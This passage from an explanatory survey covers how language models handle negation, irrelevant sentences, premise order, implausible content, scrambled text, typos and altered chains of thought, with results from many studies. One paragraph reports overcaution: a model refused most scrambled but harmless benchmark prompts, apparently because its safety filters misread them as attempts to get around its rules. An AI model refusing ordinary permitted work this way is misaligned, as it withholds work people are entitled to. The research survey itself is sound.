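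Since 24 of those answers were to base questions, the reformulations cannot be the only cause. Some of the answers may not be errors. In modern first-order logic, "All unicorns are white" does not entail "Some unicorns are white", because there may be no unicorns. If the questions rely on this kind of inference, "Cannot be determined" is correct.

### Negating the question

Another problem with negated yes/no questions is that English speakers do not always take them literally. Someone who thinks the conclusion follows will usually answer "yes" to "Does it not follow that Ann is guilty?", though on a literal reading they should answer "no".

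*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on inferences about what is probable, with the question phrased in several ways. Average accuracy was 67.6–71.4% for the positive phrasings but 29.2–58.4% for the negated ones. The phrasing "does it not follow" was especially harmful, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scoring at least 60 points lower on it than on other negated phrasings. Such a large drop in strong models on one idiomatic phrase is probably due more to how they interpret the question than to an inability to handle "not".

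The idiom cannot explain the results that Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* for questions that ask for a name or a thing. They inserted a "not" into questions that a model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" Any other city would then be a good answer. GPT-5.6 Luna still repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. On SynthWorlds, one of the two reasoning datasets they used, the figures were 68% and 65%.

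Yoon and colleagues checked that the negated questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but people rarely ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. The six open models in the study gave their original answer again when asked the negated question, and did so more often when they were more confident of that answer. This pattern is consistent with either overlooking the "not" or treating it as a mistake.

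### Saying exactly what "not" means

Models do much better when the prompt leaves less to interpretation, but strong models can handle negation even without that help. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested reasoning with rules that allow exceptions. Models with more than 90% overall accuracy generally handled negation well, except for GPT-4o, which fell to chance or below on some patterns.

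Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, made the meaning of "not" part of the instructions. They used negation as failure, which has several competing definitions that disagree when rules are circular. Take the rules "Ann is on duty if Bob is not" and "Bob is on duty if Ann is not". They have two answer sets, one with only Ann on duty and one with only Bob. Whether Ann is on duty then depends on the definition:

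| Definition | Is Ann on duty? |
|---|---|
| Credulous: accept what is true in at least one answer set | Yes |
| Skeptical: accept what is true in every answer set | No |
| Well-founded: leave such circles undecided | Undefined |
| Prolog's proof procedure: try to prove each "not" by failing to prove the opposite | The program never finishes |

The researchers generated 120 sets of rules, used a solver to compute the answers under each definition, and told the models which definition to use. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly. OpenAI's older o4-mini was nearly perfect on three of the definitions but scored 81% on the well-founded one, where it often identified a circle as undefined but still answered "false". Three smaller open models scored between 31% and 74% across the definitions.

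Even when the prompt did not define "not", Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on all 120 problems, so they seem to share a default reading of the word. The rules followed plain templates such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true", which make clear what each "not" applies to. This can be unclear in Liu and colleagues' rewritten rules, and nobody has yet reported how these two models perform on them.

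## What do irrelevant sentences, premise order and implausible content do?

Rewriting a rule with extra negations makes it harder to read, which may explain some of the changed answers. An experimenter can instead leave "not", "and", "or" and "if" alone and add an irrelevant sentence, reorder the premises, or replace ordinary nouns with implausible ones. Forward chaining would reach the same answer after each of these edits, provided that the added sentence creates no new way to prove the query and the nouns are replaced consistently.

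### Irrelevant sentences

The best-known early experiments used school arithmetic instead of logic tasks. Shi, Chen and colleagues (*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, 2023) took 100 easy problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of word problems, and added one irrelevant sentence to each. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The irrelevant addition is that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica.

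Codex, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, solved 95.0% of the original problems with a chain of thought but only 72.4% of the padded ones. Added sentences on the same topic as the problem lowered accuracy more (to 63.1%) than sentences about something unrelated, such as someone's shoe size (to 80.7%). Each of the 100 problems had about 40 padded versions, and Codex solved every version for only six problems. Many of the errors disappeared when Shi and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and took the most common one, which raised accuracy to 88.1%.

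Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, added clauses to math word problems that look relevant but aren't. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, since the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Every model tested did worse with such clauses, and the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini fell by more than 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating training examples in which a similar remark called for subtraction.

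An irrelevant sentence can also cause errors when the model never uses its number in the calculation. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that irrelevant context affected both which reasoning steps models chose and the arithmetic within those steps.

Irrelevant text affects some newer models much less. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) added increasing amounts of it to the 100 problems on which *GSM-Symbolic* is based. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell below 80% of its starting level, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's did not fall that far with the same kinds of padding.

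Irrelevant content in a logic task can take the form of rules that the proof doesn't need. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) generated problems from nonsense rules such as "If duve, then dax". When a problem listed only the 12 rules its proof needed, in the order of the proof, Google's PaLM 2-L wrote a valid proof 88.0% of the time. With ten unneeded rules added, the rate fell to between 35.0% and 36.5%, and it made little difference whether the needed rules came at the beginning, middle or end. Unneeded rules are harder to ignore than a remark on an unrelated subject because they share words with the needed rules, so the model has to work out which ones lead to the query.

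The effect seemed milder in a 2026 study by Jiang and Zhai, who added comparisons between unrelated people to their line-of-people task. GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong on 14.8% of pairs and from wrong to right on 14.6%, so its accuracy barely changed. About a quarter of its answers also changed when the original prompts were repeated, which leaves only about five percentage points to attribute to the added comparisons.

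### Premise order

Chen and colleagues built their nonsense problems mainly to study order. All the rules are definite clauses, and the query always follows. They kept the facts and rules the same and varied how closely the order of the rules matched the order in which a proof uses them. Their measure, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of rules:

τ = (pairs in proof order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

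If a proof uses rules 1, 2 and 3 in that order and the problem lists them as 1, 3, 2, two pairs of rules are in proof order and one is reversed, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. A value of 1 means the rules are listed in proof order, −1 means they are listed in reverse, and 0 means the two orders have no overall relation. The table shows how often each model wrote a valid proof when the proof needed 12 rules and there were no distractors.

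| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

All four models did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof uses them. PaLM 2-L did worst when that order was reversed, but GPT-4-turbo did not. Chen and colleagues point out that the reverse order suits a reasoner that starts from the query and works backward.

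Many of the errors were invented facts. Chen and colleagues explain that models tend to use rules in the order they appear, and make up a missing condition when the next rule doesn't yet apply. In the lamp theory, a model making this error would read "If the lamp is lit, the room is bright" first and assert that the lamp is lit before deriving it. Forward chaining would skip the rule and come back to it on the next pass.

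To be scored as correct, a model had to write a fully valid proof. At τ = 0, GPT-4-turbo failed on 18% of the problems but wrongly denied the conclusion in only 4.5%, so a yes/no test could have missed most of its errors.

Premise order can affect people too. Chen and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Girotto, Mazzocco and Tasso, which found that order mattered on modus tollens problems (if P then Q; not Q; so not P) but not on the simpler pattern "if P then Q; P; so Q". The nonsense problems use only the simpler pattern, and Chen and colleagues conclude that language models are much more sensitive to order than people are. But they didn't test people on their own problems, and people might also struggle with 12 shuffled rules about "duve" and "dax".

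In Jiang and Zhai's 2026 experiment, reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. The original premises were already in random order, so the experiment compared one random order with another and doesn't contradict the earlier result. A single premise can also be enough to answer the question, because it is always about the two ends of the line, and the person at the front is ahead in every comparison that mentions them. So the experiment doesn't show whether current models still do better when the premises follow the proof. Reordering did change some answers in Zhou, Li and colleagues' test of recent models, though some of those changes may have been random.

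Swapping the premises or using nonsense words barely affects the best models when an argument has only two premises. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 40 short arguments in four versions: the original, one with the premises swapped, one with nonsense words, and one with both changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer to all four versions 99.0% of the time, compared with 51.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

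A network can give the right answer while representing different premise orders differently. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models lists of function values, such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, and asked for results such as G(F(3)). Each problem appeared in 50 orders. The internal activity of more accurate models distinguished the orders more clearly, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.86 depending on the setting. In the setting with the longest chains, the correlation was no longer statistically significant after Tao controlled for model size.

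### Implausible content

*Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. Psychologists usually test it with *syllogisms*, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Poddar and colleagues give examples of the four possible combinations:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
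| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

The two valid arguments have the same form to a symbolic reasoner, and so do the two invalid ones. A biased reasoner tends to reject the argument about whales and accept the one about roses.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, looked for a similar effect in longer arguments. They took problems from FOLIO, whose premises mostly agree with common sense, and rewrote the premises by hand to conflict with it. For example, an edit might change "All dogs are mammals" to "All dogs are reptiles" and adjust the rest of the problem to match. The correct label stays the same, but knowledge about dogs no longer helps.

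Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, report that Wu and colleagues' rewriting could lower accuracy by 20%. They then tested five newer models on the same 81 problems, so each problem is worth about 1.2 percentage points:

| Model | Answer only: original → implausible | Chain of thought: original → implausible |
|---|---|---|
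| Mistral 7B | 85.2% → 44.4% | 87.7% → 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% → 48.1% | 92.6% → 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.0% → 65.4% | 87.7% → 86.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90.1% → 72.8% | 92.6% → 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.6% → 81.5% | 88.9% → 90.1% |

All five did significantly worse on the implausible versions when they answered directly. With a chain of thought, three of them came within two problems of their original score. The drop without it may mean the original scores overstated how well the models reason. A conclusion that is true in the real world often also follows from realistic premises, so a model can get some of the original problems right without using the premises.

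Poddar and colleagues measured belief bias on syllogisms by comparing models' accuracy when logic and the believability of the conclusion agree with their accuracy when the two conflict. Twelve of the 14 models were more accurate when the two agree, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 points. The gap was 0.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 46.9 for Llama 3.2 3B.

However, the gap also reflects how readily a model rejects arguments. Half of the 160 test items use nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues count all of their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 items in the "agree" group are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A model that rejected every argument would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points that has nothing to do with belief. More generally, a model that ignores content will have a gap of about

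0.52 × (share of invalid arguments it rejects − share of valid arguments it accepts).

| Model | Measured gap | Gap if the model ignored content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +31.6 | +23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | +12.5 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | −25 |

Llama 3.2 3B rejected almost every argument, including 84% of the valid ones, which accounts for nearly all of its apparent belief bias. Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, accepted so many arguments that its gap should have been about −25. The measured gap was −13.7, so there is probably also a belief effect of around 11 points. Across all 14 models, the tendency to accept or reject arguments explains about 7 of the 10.8 points.

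*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), a Japanese benchmark, focuses on valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions. If a test contained only such arguments, a model that accepted every argument would get full marks.

*DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise their conclusions when later evidence goes against them, and found a significant bias toward the earlier belief in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. The bias was smaller when Qwen3-32B used extended thinking.

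Poddar and colleagues contrast their best models with people, whose belief bias psychologists have documented since the 1980s. Those models seem less biased than that research suggests people are, but no human participants took the same 160-item test.

### Could the models be reading the English sensibly?

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) discusses distraction, order effects and content effects alongside human cognitive biases. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of children and some adults. But some of these responses may not be errors, because people normally assume that a writer mentions something for a reason, and they fill gaps with what they already know. In the kiwi problem, the word "but" suggests an exception, and school problems rarely include unnecessary numbers.

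In stories, the order of sentences also suggests the order of events. Chen and colleagues reordered arithmetic problems as well. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in twenties, pays a bill after getting home, triples his money and changes it into fives. The text then mentions that he lost ten bills on the way home. The lost bills must be twenties, which leaves him with 240 fives, but a model that follows the order of the text will subtract ten fives at the end and get 290. Missing the order of events was the most common identified cause of GPT-4-turbo's errors on these problems. The text contains the necessary clue, but it is easy to overlook, and a careful writer would have put the loss first.

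Clearer instructions are one way to test this explanation. When Shi and colleagues told Codex to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions", its accuracy on the padded problems rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, still far below the 95.0% on the originals. The assumption that every sentence matters therefore probably caused some of the errors, but most of them remained even with the instruction. Codex still had to work out which sentence was irrelevant.

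Mirzadeh and colleagues instead put eight solved problems in the prompt, each containing an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. This did not help Llama 3 8B, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Subtracting the small kiwis is hard to defend as a reasonable reading of the problem after eight examples that ignore such remarks.

Poddar and colleagues give the clearest instructions for testing belief bias. They asked "whether the conclusion of a given syllogism follows from the premises" and defined "correct" and "incorrect" in those terms, so the task can't reasonably be read as judging the conclusion by general knowledge. The labels are still unfortunate, because "incorrect" is also the word people would normally use for a false claim, such as that whales walk.

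Wu and colleagues asked models whether the premises entail the conclusion. They separately checked that each model had accepted the implausible setting by showing it an original premise and its rewritten version and asking which was true. A model that passes this check has understood the new premise, but it may still use background knowledge in a longer argument.

Errors on the nonsense problems are the hardest to explain as sensible misreadings. Nobody has background knowledge about "duve", the rules don't tell a story, and Chen and colleagues asked the model to state at each step whether it was using a fact or a rule. A model that cites a fact missing from the list has made a mistake under any reasonable reading of the problem.

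## Does longer reasoning make models robust?

A model that writes out its steps can check whether the prompt actually states a fact. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 often do this unprompted. Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls roughly how much they write, so an experimenter can test the effect of longer reasoning by giving one model the same prompts at several settings.

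The results so far are mixed. Reasoning helped models handle implausible premises and stacked negations, but it lowered GPT-5.4's score on problems involving "all" and "some" and did not stop DeepSeek R1 from accepting a suggested wrong answer.

### A line of people, without reasoning

Jiang and Zhai ran their line-of-people task with and without reasoning. Their program puts n people in a random order and writes one premise comparing each pair of neighbors, for a total of n − 1 premises. Half the correct answers are "yes". The main test used lines of 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of problems at each size. Each pair consists of an original problem and a reworded, reshuffled version of it.

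A single premise about someone at the end of the line can be enough to replace what looks like a chain of up to 1,023 deductions. The people at the ends are easy to identify because each appears in only one premise, while everyone else appears in two. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut. Errors on long lines may therefore come from failing to find or read one sentence, and correct answers don't show that a model can carry out a long deduction.

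The paper's sample prompt also contains a rewording mistake. To reword "Mark is in front of Donna" using "behind", the program has to swap the names, giving "Donna is behind Mark". The printed prompt has "Mark is behind Donna", which makes it impossible to tell whether the first person is in front of the last. The mistake can't be common in the data, because GPT-4.1 answered 98.5% of the reworded eight-person problems correctly.

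The table shows GPT-4.1's results at five of the nine sizes.

| People in line | First version correct | Second version correct | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.5% | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| 16 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| 256 | 89.5% | 86.0% | 81.5% |
| 1,024 | 77.5% | 68.5% | 67.3% |

On problems with 1,024 people, GPT-4.1's success on one wording barely predicted its success on the other. It got the first version right for 77.5% of the pairs and both versions right for 56.8%. So when it got the first version right, it also got the second right about 73% of the time (56.8/77.5), hardly better than its 68.5% on the second version overall.

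None of the six models in this main test used reasoning. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were limited to a short answer, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini ran at minimal effort and produced no reasoning tokens, and the two Qwen models ran with thinking mode off. The same is true of the results from this task in earlier sections.

### Left and right, vorpward and morpward

Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "to the left of" and "to the right of" does not change the logic, and the program kept the names and premise order the same. Averaged over all sizes, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the first version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. GPT-4.1 dropped from second to fourth of the six models.

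GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the left/right questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. Given its overall accuracy, this means it got about 99% of the "yes" questions right but only about 43% of the "no" questions. Its accuracy rose to 83.8% on the reworded version.

Such a preference also inflates invariance. A model that ignored the question and said "yes" 90% of the time at random would give matching answers to 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). Jiang and Zhai correct for this with

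κ = (ι − c) / (1 − c), where c = q² + (1 − q)².

Here ι is invariance, q is the share of "yes" answers and c is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer to both members of 75.3% of the eight-person pairs, but its accuracy there was below 60% and its κ averaged 0.00 over all sizes. GPT-4.1's average κ fell from 0.75 to 0.33 with the switch to left and right.

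Consistent renaming doesn't affect forward chaining, so invented words can test whether language models are equally robust. Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1% with "more zorbic than" and "less zorbic than". It failed with "vorpward of" and "morpward of", as did every other model Jiang and Zhai tested on these words, all with κ at 0.03 or below. The prompt defined the two words as opposites, but models had to apply that new rule. The "zorbic" problems require no new rule because the familiar words "more" and "less" already show the opposition.

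### Rules without a shortcut

Jiang and Zhai also tested eight models on definite clauses, the kind of rule that forward chaining handles. The statements were nonsense words, and the second version changed "If a and b, then c" to "c holds whenever a and b hold". In half the problems the query followed. In the other half the program had broken the derivation at one point, leaving a rule that still concluded the query, so a model could not answer just by looking for such a rule. These are GPT-4.1's results:

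| Rules | Both versions right | Both wrong | Exactly one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.0% | 1.5% | 8.5% |
| 16 | 39.5% | 28.5% | 32.0% |
| 128 | 44.0% | 44.0% | 12.0% |

Once the problems had 32 rules, all eight models scored within four points of the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 gave matching answers to 88% of the pairs with 128 rules, but half of those answers were wrong. Forward chaining would solve all of these problems almost instantly.

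These models also answered without reasoning, and the paper reports no results for this task with reasoning on. That matters for the next result, because reasoning made the biggest difference on the task with a shortcut.

### Turning up the effort

Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5.4 the line-of-people problems at four effort settings. Reasoning tokens are averages for the first and second versions.

| Effort | First version correct | Second version correct | Same answer to both | Reasoning tokens |
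|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 0 / 0 |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 1,014 / 1,545 |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 1,641 / 2,718 |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2,052 / 3,455 |

Reasoning removed nearly all the errors and most of the sensitivity to wording. A model's answers can vary at random even when a problem is repeated exactly, so the effect of wording is the difference in consistency between exact repeats and reworded pairs. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer both times for 90.3% of exact repeats and 79.2% of reworded pairs, a difference of 11 points. At medium reasoning effort, the figures were 98.8% and 98.4%, a difference of 0.4 points.

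The reworded versions still took at least 50% more reasoning tokens than the originals at every setting. For the longest lines, with 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 gave matching answers to only 78.0% of pairs at low effort, but to nearly 100% at medium and high effort.

A model can also reach its token limit before it answers. With thinking switched on and a limit of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B got at least 99.6% of its finished answers right but often failed to finish. Counting unfinished answers as wrong, its accuracy was 87.0% on the first version and 79.1% on the second. It gave matching answers to only 75.4% of pairs, close to its 72.1% with thinking switched off. Nearly all of its errors with thinking on were unfinished answers, and rewording still produced more of them.

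### What happened with 2,048 people

Doubling the line once more gave very different results:

| Effort | First version correct | Second version correct | Same answer to both | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 0 / 0 |
| Low | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% | 3,623 / 910 |
| Medium | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% | 10,230 / 7,412 |
| High | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% | 15,130 / 16,641 |

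At high effort, GPT-5.4 got 94.0% of the first versions right but only 65.0% of the second. No answer hit the token limit. The second versions were longer but also differed in other ways, so the drop does not show that reasoning fails to keep a model accurate once a problem is long enough.

For these GPT-5.4 tests, the program reworded the smaller problems by turning around only a single block of comparisons at the back of the line. With 2,048 people, it decided separately for each comparison, as if by tossing a coin, so the two phrasings were mixed irregularly along the whole line. The drop to 65.0% could be due to the length, the irregular mixture or both.

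Some evidence suggests that the mixture matters. Jiang and Zhai also ran GPT-5.4 without reasoning on smaller problems where the reworded comparisons were scattered, and its accuracy on the second version was 74.9% instead of 82.6%. The block pattern may make the shortcut easier to use, because the one sentence about the person at the back then always starts with that person's name. Running the scattered versions at high effort with 1,024 people would help separate the two causes, but the paper doesn't include that run. The change of method affected only the second versions, so the small drop on the first versions, from nearly 100% to 94.0%, is easier to attribute to length.

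GPT-5.4 was most consistent at low effort but got only 53.0% of the reworded problems right. It used an average of 910 tokens on each, too few to go through 2,047 comparisons, and mostly gave the same answer.

### Scrambled mathematics problems

The effort experiment used one model and one simple task, whereas *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. A program reformatted each problem in 13 exactly reversible ways. Some changes were mild, such as writing "not not" before adjectives and numbers, or replacing p with "3(p)" and explaining that "3(p)" means p. Others scrambled the text, for example by reversing the letters of every word, alternating the words of two problems, or running the text down one column of a grid and up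 the next (the "vertical snake"). Except for "not not", the prompt included a description of the change and an instruction to undo it before solving the problem.

GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% in accuracy across the 13 changes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost much more. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking lost 47%, and the smaller Nemotron-7B lost 53%. All of these models had reasoning switched on, with GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, so a long chain of thought is not enough by itself to make a model robust. Golikov and colleagues did not run the same models without reasoning, so their results don't show how much it helped.

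Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, about as much as the weakest open models, but its loss came from refusing most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. Refusals aren't evidence of bad reasoning, so counting them as wrong answers would make the model's reasoning look much worse than it was.

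The other models' losses reflect difficulty reading scrambled text more than difficulty with mathematics. Language models receive text in tokens that usually cover several letters, so breaking words into single letters gives them very different input. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when every second line ran backward but 65% on the vertical snake, although the mathematics was the same. Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1% on the same two versions. Answers also counted as wrong if the model reached 32,000 tokens before finishing, and unscrambling a problem uses some of those tokens.

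A theorem prover has no advantage here, because it would reject a scrambled formula as a syntax error unless someone first wrote a program to unscramble it. Only the double negations and the consistent renamings correspond to something in logic, and Golikov and colleagues report that all the models handled those relatively well.

They also tested whether a model's own earlier reasoning can interfere with its later reasoning. They put several unrelated, unscrambled AIME problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open-weight model did worse on a problem when it had to solve others first, while the closed models were less affected. In three of the open models, they measured *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. While these models solved the last problem, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in their middle and late layers still went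 to the earlier problems.

Golikov and colleagues see this as a basic limitation of the attention mechanism. The measurement alone can't establish that, because attention to earlier text may be harmless, and some answers also hit the token limit. But it is a plausible drawback of longer reasoning, since every step a model writes adds text that it has to ignore later.

### Typos

Typing mistakes are more common in practice than scrambled grids. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, extra spaces, stray punctuation and paraphrases to well-known tests, including LogiQA, a set of logic exam questions. They measured the drop in accuracy under the worst edit of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. For changes to individual words, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points and GPT-5 lost 9.3. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result is weak evidence of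 how it would perform at a higher setting. Both losses also include some random variation, because the worst of several single runs will usually score below the original even if the edits have no effect.

Romanou and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.5 use chain-of-thought reasoning on questions with three of the most harmful edits: typos, extra spaces and missing small words such as "the". Reasoning corrected 4% of the answers and made 1.7% wrong, so accuracy rose. But the accuracy lost to the edits shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points, about 15%, because reasoning helped on the clean questions nearly as much as on the edited ones.

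That is a much smaller benefit than GPT-5.4 got on the line-of-people task. One likely reason is that many of these questions test knowledge. A model can reread a list of premises, but rereading won't supply a fact it doesn't know, and chain of thought did little to improve scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Another explanation, from Romanou and colleagues, is that reasoning helps only if the edit doesn't damage the reasoning too. A second model graded the written reasoning and found it worse when the question contained errors, and worse reasoning went with lower accuracy. This correlation fits their explanation, but a hard question could also cause both the poor reasoning and the wrong answer.

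### Tampering with the reasoning

An experimenter can also damage the reasoning directly. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, cut them off at a chosen point, changed the text and let the same model continue. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models on 326 logic problems that all nine had solved, such as ordering seven objects and spotting invalid arguments. Each model continued each of its altered chains eight times.

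The table shows how often four of the models still reached the correct answer when the change came a tenth of the way through. The first two are small models trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, EXAONE Deep comes from LG, and QwQ from Alibaba. The numbers in their names are parameter counts in billions.

| Change to the chain of thought | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | EXAONE-Deep-32B | QwQ-32B |
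|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct next step by another model | 64.6% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Paraphrase of everything so far | 72.8% | 91.3% | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Random characters | 59.9% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| A paragraph from Wikipedia | 57.0% | 96.9% | 90.1% | 96.3% |
| A wrong step | 56.9% | 98.4% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| A made-up fact | 59.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| The start of reasoning on another topic | 55.8% | 64.8% | 41.0% | 98.7% |

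The first row is the closest to a control, since a correct step shouldn't do any harm. The smallest model still failed a third of the time in that row, probably because it had solved some of the problems by luck. Compared with that row, a wrong step lowered its score by about eight points and the larger models' scores by one point or less. Larger models also stayed accurate after repeated tampering. After five wrong steps, with a paragraph of its own reasoning between each, QwQ-32B still got 99.1% right. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 94.2% after one wrong step to 84.9% after five.

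von Recum and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are generally robust to all seven changes, but the last row of the table is a large exception. The inserted text was a single sentence in the style of a reasoning model, such as "Okay, so I need to think about how quantum entanglement works." EXAONE-Deep-32B recovered from it only 41.0% of the time when it came early and 81.0% when it came near the end. A false statement about the problem did far less damage than a harmless sentence about something else, perhaps because the false statement at least kept the model on the problem.

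Adding the word "Wait" after the inserted text was often enough for a model to recover. It raised the share of problems that models solved in most of their eight attempts by an average of 20.5 percentage points for early changes of topic, but by at most 3.2 points for the other six changes. So the models could still solve many of these problems but needed a cue to stop and reconsider. They often produced such cues themselves. Sentences expressing doubt became more common right after most of the changes, and reasoning chains that reached the right answer contained slightly more of them.

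Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The paraphrases left out most of the hesitation, and the models continued in the same confident style. They expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning in about 7.6% of the sentences that followed, compared with 15.3% in untouched chains. Across the mathematics, science and logic problems, paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, though it helped the smallest model on logic, possibly because a much larger model had written the paraphrase. Of 100 logic paraphrases checked, 8 did not match the original reasoning, so lost content may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

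Forward chaining cannot recover from a false step. Suppose someone adds "The curtains are open" to the set C while the program works through the lamp theory. The program never removes anything from C, so it will conclude that the room is bright and the cat is awake, even if the battery is flat. A proof checker would catch the error, because no premise or rule supports the added statement. QwQ-32B nearly always recovered from such errors without a checker, but nothing guarantees that it will on the next problem.

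## Why do trained networks depend on surface features?

A transformer can carry out forward chaining, so a neural network can be as reliable as that algorithm. Zhang and colleagues proved this in 2022 for BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, on a class of problems called SimpleLogic. The problems contain only definite clauses. Each problem has 5 to 30 statements such as "Alice is happy", at most four times as many rules, and up to three conditions per rule. All the problems follow one English template, so they don't involve ambiguous wording or require background knowledge.

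A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. The theorem is that a BERT with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most n − 2 steps, given the right parameters. Zhang and colleagues proved it by writing out parameters that work:

1. The first layer turns each rule into a list with slots for three conditions and a conclusion. Every slot holds a code for the statement's name and a truth value. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, dummy conditions that are always true fill the gaps.
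2. In each later layer, attention links every condition to the conclusions that have the same code and copies their truth value across. The copy is imperfect. It lies between 0.8 and 1 if a matching conclusion is true, and between 0 and 0.2 if none is.
3. The layer adds the three copied values to get s, and gives the rule's conclusion the truth value 10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

If all three conditions are true, s is at least 2.4 and the formula gives 1. If any is false, s is at most 2.2 and the formula gives 0. Each layer therefore performs one round of forward chaining on all the rules at once. In the lamp theory, successive layers would derive that the lamp is lit, that the room is bright and that the cat is awake.

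Zhang and colleagues programmed these parameters into a standard 12-layer BERT, which then solved every problem of up to ten steps. So if a trained BERT fails on six-step problems, the cause isn't a lack of capacity.

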